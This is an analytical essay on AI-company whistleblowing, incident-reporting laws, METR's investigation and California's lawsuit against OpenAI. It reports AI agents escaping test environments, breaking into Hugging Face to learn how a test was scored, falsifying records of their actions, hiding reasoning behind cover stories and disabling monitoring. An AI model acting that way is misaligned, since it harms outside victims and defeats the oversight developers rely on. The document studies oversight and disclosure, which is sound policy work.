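The engineer more easily has a duty under Davis's test, because she has to show that the company is doing wrong but not that speaking out will work. If it is seriously wrong to expose the public to a grave risk after a week of testing, the company has already done wrong, even if nobody gets hurt, whereas if a week was a defensible choice, she isn't complicit in any wrong. She may still be uncertain, but about whether the company took enough care, which an insider is much better placed to judge than whether the model will cause a disaster.

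The complicity test also has odd results. An accountant who happened to see the test schedule would have no duty, since her work did not contribute, although her warning might be just as useful. An engineer might think she could escape complicity by resigning quietly, which would do nothing for the public. Davis held that only a current insider can blow the whistle, so a researcher who speaks after leaving would not count as a whistleblower. That seems too narrow for AI, where a model may stay in use for years after someone who helped to train it leaves.

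Coxon seems to have had both kinds of reason. He did not want to take part in the industry's rush towards self-improving AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is a worry about complicity. He also urged other researchers to demand different conditions, which makes sense only if he hoped to prevent the harm.

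De George's test is the better guide to whether an employee may speak about a danger that is serious, uncertain and legal, and Davis's explains why some employees feel that they must. Neither helps much with deciding what to say. A sensible rule would be for employees to claim no more than they can support. An engineer can say that her team asked for a month and got a week, and leave others to judge how dangerous that was.

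### How silence can end suddenly

People often wait to see whether anyone else will speak out. The economist Timur Kuran studied this in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), partly to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. He argued that people hide an opinion when they expect to suffer for expressing it, and that each person has a threshold, the amount of open support at which they will stop hiding their opinion. One person speaking out can bring another over their threshold, which can start a cascade.

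The earlier inequality, in which an employee speaks when p × V > r × L, shows where a threshold might come from. For the engineer with revocable equity, V is $2 million and L is $2.5 million. Suppose each colleague who has already spoken adds 5 percentage points to her 10% chance of changing the outcome and takes 1 point off her 20% chance of retaliation. After two colleagues have spoken, speaking is worth $400,000 to her and her expected loss is $450,000, so she stays silent. She reaches her threshold after three, when the figures are $500,000 and $425,000, and she speaks.

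The table shows three invented teams of ten people. Each number is how many colleagues must speak before that person does.

| Team | Thresholds | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| C | 0, and nine people who are not worried | 1 |

In team A, one person speaks, and everyone else is waiting for at least two colleagues to speak first. Team B is the same except that one person needs only one colleague to go first. She joins, which is enough for the next person, and soon all ten have spoken. An outsider who saw only one critic in each of teams A and C could not tell that one more critic would have led the rest of team A to speak, while team C was content.

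The model does not show whether the hidden opinion is correct. Kuran also recognised that pressure can reverse, so that after a cascade people may hide their doubts about the new majority view. If alarm became the expected attitude at an AI company, some employees might sound more worried than they are.

### September 2026

Coxon posted his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

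Two of his colleagues, who did not resign, confirmed parts of this the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan reports that Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity.

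Others followed within days. The Irish Times reported that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". On Thursday, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group, which had started informally, wanted tougher protections and a way for staff to act together when an employer broke its safety promises. Mishkin suggested that people considering leaving also ask how they could use their leverage by staying.

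Much of this fits Kuran's model. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast. One Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told the newspaper that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. The risk he described was to their reputation rather than their pay, and it would shrink quickly once a senior colleague had said the same thing.

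But the July break-in may also have changed what people privately believed. If a thousand researchers became more worried that month, many would have spoken up in the following weeks even if none had been hiding their views. Private meetings and group chats are better evidence of hidden opinions than the timing. The public part of the cascade was also fairly small. Reporters named only a handful of current employees, and the dozen who described the private discussions to the newspaper did so anonymously.

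A staff coalition could help employees who are reluctant to speak out first. It could, for example, collect pledges in confidence and publish them only after 50 people had signed, so that anyone willing to speak as one of 50 would not have to speak alone. Signatories would have to trust the organiser with a list that the company might badly want to see.

### Why the February resignations had less effect

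Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that he was leaving. His letter warned that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he wanted, among other things, to write poetry. Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertisers would gain a way to manipulate people who had confided in the chatbot.

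Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported the two resignations as part of a wave of departures by people whose job was to build safeguards. Neither seems to have prompted many colleagues to speak out. In September, Reporter.gr described Coxon's exit as one of the first from Anthropic over AI safety, in an article that also mentioned the researcher who had left to pursue poetry.

Their messages probably explain some of the difference. Hitzig had a specific complaint about one company's business model, and a researcher at Anthropic or Google had no particular reason to add to it. Sharma's warning covered many crises and gave colleagues no obvious position to support. Coxon made a short claim about what his colleagues already believed and asked them to act on it. Hubinger and Marks could confirm it in a few sentences, which made it much harder to dismiss him as one unhappy employee.

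Events probably mattered more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without their developers noticing, models at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped their test environments, and more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter. OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly called for caution the day before Coxon resigned. All of this would have lowered people's thresholds. If Coxon had posted the same words in February, they might well have had as little effect as Sharma's.

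Three resignations are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Under Kuran's model, the February resignations may also have had more effect than was visible, because someone who once needed five others to speak first and now needs only two will still stay silent until two have spoken.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios published an account based on anonymous sources. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that:

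- both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones
- these models have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests
- the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them
- many employees no longer believe that the companies can release such models safely

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get some of the benefit through scientific, mathematical and business products, without full access to the model. Researchers warned that internal use has its own risks.

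An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even against its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied the main claims. Some employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article includes no response from executives to that charge.

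Two dozen sources are a lot for an article of this kind, so Mills is unlikely to have been misled by one or two people with a grudge. But they are few compared with the more than 1,100 people who signed the July letter, and journalists tend to hear from people who want to talk. The article is therefore good evidence of a serious debate in both companies, but much weaker evidence of how many employees hold each view.

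The claims also vary in how well outsiders can check them. Anthropic and OpenAI have used unreleased models to solve famous mathematical problems, so outsiders can see the gap in capability. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of dishonesty, which makes the claim about misleading reasoning more plausible. But the sources gave no model names, failure rates or test descriptions to show what "difficult, if not impossible" to control meant, so the phrase could describe a model that escaped once in 10,000 attempts or one that escaped routinely.

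### Opinion and checkable fact

In its September article, Axios called the warnings from Anthropic's researchers "impossible to validate or appraise". This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's 10%. Nobody can check his estimate in time for the answer to be useful, and it may not depend much on inside knowledge. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey question had no ten-year limit, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people without access to Anthropic's latest models had already reached roughly the same estimate.

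Some critics say that warnings about AI ending the world are advertising, since they imply that the company's product is very powerful. Axios reports that these critics also suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting regulation that would favour large, established companies. Such suspicion is more reasonable when an executive gives the warning than when a researcher resigns over the danger. A researcher who says that the company has no plan is also not obviously promoting its product.

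Many of the statements include factual claims as well as opinions. Hubinger was in a position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he said it did not. The company could refute him by publishing one. An anonymous survey could test Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried. An official with the power to demand internal messages could check Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public. That claim would matter to investors because, as Nolan explains, companies must disclose their risks before selling shares to the public.

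Confidentiality also pushes employees towards general statements. According to Computer Weekly, the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. An employee can say she is frightened without revealing secrets, but she may be sued for describing a failed test, so the most useful public warnings are often the riskiest to give. A general warning can still prompt a journalist or legislator to ask the company for its records.

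## Disclosure of incidents and test results by companies and outside evaluators

Some safety information becomes public without any employee taking a risk. The law may require a developer to publish test results or report an accident, the victim of an accident may describe it, and an outside evaluator may publish what it found.

Developers usually publish test results when they release a model. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for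 five years.

This duty does not apply to models kept inside the company. The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

### What counts as an incident

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident, which means any of these events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
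2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone or caused enormous damage. If criminals stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

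The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition. New York brought its law into line with California's in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most frontier developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen explain that it instead sets a deadline for each type of harm and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured.

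| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European AI Office |

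The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies who receives incident reports in New York.

The states also differ on how sure a company must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report it. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York's duty also applies when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and Illinois has a similar rule. A developer that is still investigating can argue in California that it has not discovered an incident yet, but that argument would be much harder to make in New York or Illinois.

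After the first report, the EU code requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

The public sees very little of what is in incident reports, which California and Illinois both exempt from public-records requests. California's emergency office will publish an annual summary from January 2027, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029, but both must be anonymised and aggregated. A reader might learn that the state had reviewed three incidents, but not which companies had them. Members of the public can also report incidents to these offices, which could be useful when a victim notices one before the developer does.

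### From the attack to the reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to publish an account of it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's infrastructure, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and fixed the flaw that let the agents in. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords.

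When Hugging Face first warned people about the attack, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, and it made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face began warning people about an attacker it could not identify. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

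The first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable model without naming it, and outlined what the two had done. Journalists and security researchers wanted much more detail. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report after its review, but gave no date.

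Hugging Face released a detailed technical timeline on 27 July that ran to 23 printed pages (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement. In them, OpenAI (2026) said that the more capable model, which it had first described as "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the models had got into four accounts at four other services during the incident, using login details already exposed online.

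OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day the evaluator METR published its own. By then OpenAI had found that in late May one of its internal teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, so the company deserves some credit for publishing it.

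OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding that its models were responsible, sooner than any of the four legal deadlines. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because an effective warning would have had to come in June, when the people who had seen the early signs did not yet realise what they meant.

### Whether California required a report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident do not apply. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this seems too broad. SB 53 excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's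 test measured how well models could exploit software flaws.

The fourth part of the definition remains, and METR's later findings make it harder to decide than it seemed in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents did extensive research into falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained some falsified entries.

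OpenAI could defend not reporting on several grounds. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and may not have been trying to escape the notice of OpenAI's staff. All the falsification METR found was small in scale. The agents got out of their environment mainly by exploiting technical flaws, which a court might not regard as "deceptive techniques". The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI did call the attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which would support the case for reporting, but cheating on a test is much less serious than a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had a respectable argument for not reporting, though a cautious company would probably have reported anyway.

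It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that could mean a phone call to the police. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot find out through a records request, and the anonymised summary due from January may not reveal it either.

The EU code fits the attack better, since the attack could fairly be called a "serious cybersecurity breach". But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on that exception for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

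### The terms of METR's investigation

An external evaluator's findings depend on its agreement with the developer as well as its skill. The evaluator's access limits which claims it can check, the contract sets the questions it investigates, and its publication rights affect how much of its findings others can read. METR published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in unusual detail.

Two METR employees and a METR contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with the company on 29 July to investigate seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

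Because of these limits, METR did not investigate the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not examine the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's response to the attack, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents.

In July, METR listed what independent investigators would need to investigate thoroughly, and The Decoder summarises the list. The table compares that list with what METR got.

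| What METR said investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 records of agents' work, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

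OpenAI said it had withdrawn the prototype from its own researchers too. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just attacked another company, but it meant that METR could not test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse, in slightly different conditions.

METR received more complete records as its investigation went on. It originally expected to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 records, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator with only those records would see the worst agents and could easily misjudge the rest. After METR pointed out the gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the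 agents' activity on the board. There were far too many records for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and expect some errors remain.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could always describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated at the top of the report that no important redactions remained unexplained. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it had done so. Readers can see where something is missing, which is much better than an unmarked cut, but they have to trust METR that it wasn't important.

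METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. Its need for future access probably influences it more than the free use does. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, but that it stands by its conclusions.

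From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with appropriate redactions. Such an auditor has less reason than METR to worry about being invited back, though the developer still chooses whom to hire. The audit checks whether the company has complied with its legal duties and its own safety framework, so it would not replace an investigation into why a group of agents attacked somebody.

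### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

Several states had already asked OpenAI about the wider pattern that METR's agreement left out. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, requested all materials on any earlier incident in which an OpenAI model or agent accessed a computer system without permission.

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that since the attack, outside researchers and OpenAI itself have found other cases in which agents used websites and communicated online in ways the company did not intend. One case involved an attack on Australia's health service, according to the Bulgarian news article *Калифорния съди OpenAI*.

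California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted to investigators over 80 cases of losing control of its agents in tests, but had told the public about only 27. No court has tested the allegation.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. According to the fullest account of his reply, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he pointed to the technical report, the separate independent report, OpenAI's notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. These are fair points about the company's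 general conduct, but they do not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. "Lost control" might describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into another company. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have affected nobody outside OpenAI, and the company may have privately told the victims of others. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot judge any of this from a total count of incidents, and the state says it cannot either, because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

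Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's models therefore already had internet access, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to break out of their environment. A company could fix Anthropic's fault by checking the connection before each test, but OpenAI had to rebuild much of its isolation and monitoring. Anthropic's case would also be harder to fit under the fourth part of California's definition unless its models had deceived the company as well.

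Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit a failure of its own, or prompted it to look for one, although the timing alone is not enough to establish this. Meta has since made a similar admission. KQED reported in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar, but warned that this did not mean nothing had happened.

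### Reasons to wait and the cost of waiting

Security is the best reason to hold back some details of an incident. OpenAI's models had found and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and anyone who learned how it worked before the maker fixed it could have used it too. OpenAI told the maker privately and published only an outline of the attack, which protected the software's other users while still informing the public. Security can justify keeping a method secret for some weeks, but it rarely justifies hiding the incident itself.

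An unfinished investigation is a weaker reason to delay disclosure, because a company can say what it has not yet established and correct the notice later. Hugging Face published a useful notice when it did not know who had attacked it, and its users could replace their access tokens without knowing. Early accounts do contain mistakes, and OpenAI needed a week to clear up what kind of model had been involved. The EU code envisages a similar process of correction, with an early report, regular updates and a final account. OpenAI's public statements in July and August roughly followed that pattern.

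Liability may be the strongest deterrent to disclosure, though companies seldom mention it. KPBS reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its lawsuit, so an admission can become evidence against the company that makes it. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that silence is safer. Confidential reports to a state office reduce this problem only partly, because the state can still act on them, and they leave other developers and the public uninformed. A duty to disclose that applied to every developer would work better, because companies that disclosed incidents would no longer look worse than competitors that had said nothing.

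Secrecy is harmful because other companies' systems may have the same fault. METR notes that people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. If OpenAI had published a short warning in early June, another developer could have searched its own systems for the same behaviour, and companies like Hugging Face could have watched for attacks by AI agents. Nobody can say whether this would have prevented the July attack, but the warning would have done OpenAI little harm beyond some embarrassment.

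None of the three state laws would clearly have required that warning, because the events of late May hurt nobody and may not have involved deception. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One way would be to require reports of near misses and to define them by simple facts, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Staff could then report the event without first working out how dangerous it was.

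Such a rule would produce some trivial reports, which the state office would have to sort through. But if the number of incidents in California's complaint is any guide, the office would receive something like 80 reports from OpenAI, which a small team could read.

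## How regulators and courts act on a disclosure

After reading a report, an agency still has to decide whether to pursue it, obtain the evidence, and get the company or a court to change something. A case can stall at any of these steps, often without anyone outside the agency knowing why.

### From a report to a remedy

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example writes to her state's attorney general, who enforces state law and can sue companies on the public's behalf. She says her company released a model after a week of testing, although its safety team had asked for a month.

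An agency needs no special power to receive a whistleblower's letter, but to act on it, the agency needs authority over the subject and a safe way to ask the whistleblower questions. If the whistleblower chose an agency with no power over AI companies, or wrote anonymously and left no way to reply, the case may go no further.

Staff then assess whether the facts the whistleblower describes could break a law, which requires people who understand how developers test models. If the company's decision was dangerous but lawful, the office may drop the case because it has no violation to act on. If the company had publicly promised a month of testing, the office might be able to treat the promise as a deceptive statement. Outsiders learn very little about this stage. For example, the public cannot tell whether the Securities and Exchange Commission rejected the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts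 or is still working on it.

If the report looks credible, the office asks for documents. It can begin with a letter. On 4 August 2026, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a request about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force of its own. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or answers that a court can enforce. Alabama joined the August letter and issued a subpoena about three weeks later, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A company can still answer a subpoena slowly, black out large parts of the documents or argue that the request is too broad. The agency then has to ask a judge to order a full answer, and may spend months on that before it sees anything useful.

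With enough evidence, the agency can negotiate a settlement or sue. In a settlement, the company typically agrees to make changes or pay money without admitting that it broke the law. Settling is usually faster than a trial, but the public may never see the documents. In a lawsuit, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, notes that court cases can reveal a lot about secretive technology companies if the parties don't settle before trial.

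Evidence from one case can also help in another. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Less than four weeks later, the Florida Attorney General's Office quoted the diary in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

At the end of a case, a court can order the company to stop a practice, adopt a safeguard or pay a penalty. Somebody then has to check that the company obeys, which for an AI developer requires access to its internal systems. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an order about one model could easily arrive after customers have moved to a much later one. An order about how the company tests all its models would stay useful for longer.

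### How an inspection can expose the person who reported

When an agency assesses a report, it may have only the employee's word. An inspection could confirm what she said, but the company would notice and might guess why the agency came.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) models an agency, a company that may be misbehaving and an employee who knows whether it is. The agency cannot verify the employee's message, and the company can threaten to punish her if the agency intervenes. If the agency intervenes only after a message, any intervention reveals to the company that she reported it. The company also loses nothing by making the threat as long as it works, because it never has to punish a silent employee. An agency whose interventions depend too closely on reports may therefore stop receiving them.

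One solution is to inspect some companies that nobody has reported. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone at a given company makes a report, and that the agency inspects after every report. If it also inspects a share x of the companies without a report, the probability that an inspected company has a whistleblower is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × x)

If the agency inspects only in response to reports, x is zero and the probability that someone reported an inspected company is 100%. If x is 20%, the agency inspects 10 of every 100 companies because of a report and 18 of the other 90 without one, so the probability falls to 10 out of 28, or about 36%. The last column of the table assumes that five employees knew about the problem and that at most one of them reported it.

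| Companies inspected without a report | Inspections per 100 companies | Chance that someone reported | Chance for each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 69% | 14% |
| 20% | 28 | 36% | 7% |
| 50% | 55 | 18% | 4% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 2% |

The extra inspections also make threats more damaging for the company to carry out. At 20%, if a company punished a suspect after every inspection, there would be no whistleblower in 64% of cases, and it would lose good staff without any benefit. But the benefit of extra inspections shrinks as x rises. Going from 20% to 50% nearly doubles the number of inspections and lowers the probability that a whistleblower prompted a given inspection by only 18 points.

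Ignoring some reports would be a poor substitute. If an agency inspected after only 80% of reports and kept x at 20%, the probability would fall from 36% to 31%, and the agency would leave one warning in five unexamined.

There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, so an agency would have to spread its inspections over time. If it decided every quarter whether to inspect each of five developers, the same rates would produce about two inspections a year that follow a report and three or four that don't, which seems affordable. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 correspond to the last row of the table, where nobody can infer from an inspection whether anyone made a report.

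Even in a routine inspection, inspectors could expose the employee who made a disclosure by what they ask for. If they went straight to a test schedule that only three people had seen, the company would have three suspects. It would be safer to request the same standard set of records from every developer and look for the schedule among them.

A public incident also protects employees who report concerns, because it gives the agency an obvious reason to investigate. Someone who contacted California about OpenAI in October 2026, when the state's investigation was already public, would have been harder to identify than someone whose report had started the investigation.

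Larger fines do not necessarily make reports more useful. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who may wrong several people, each of whom decides whether to report it. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the offence, each victim's decision depends more on whether she expects others to report, and the reports can become almost uninformative. Pei and Strulovici suggest reducing the punishment as one remedy. Their result applies better to separate wrongs against separate people than to one rushed test that a whole team saw, so it is only a weak argument against heavy fines for AI developers.

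### California's investigation of OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. On 30 September he announced a subpoena of OpenAI that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A company spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

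In its later complaint, the state objects that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to a passage reprinted in The Vanguard USA. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, Myrow reports. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company chooses what to present in a briefing, and an investigator needs the internal records to check it.

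Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after announcing the subpoena. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena first, but a lawsuit lets the state both obtain discovery and seek a remedy. The investigation had already led OpenAI to admit more than 80 losses of control.

### Why the state used two older laws

The state is suing both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The two legal claims roughly match the accusations of misleading the public and endangering it.

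The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company instead deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California AG Issues AI Advisories* (Nahra, 2025) describes earlier advice from Bonta's office that the law's "broad, sweeping language" was meant to reach new forms of deception, including those involving AI.

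The second claim is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim lets the state ask a court to address continuing danger as well as past damage. But it may be harder to win, since a judge might doubt that an attack on one company affected a considerable number of people. The state can point to other incidents, including the June attack on an Australian government health portal. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

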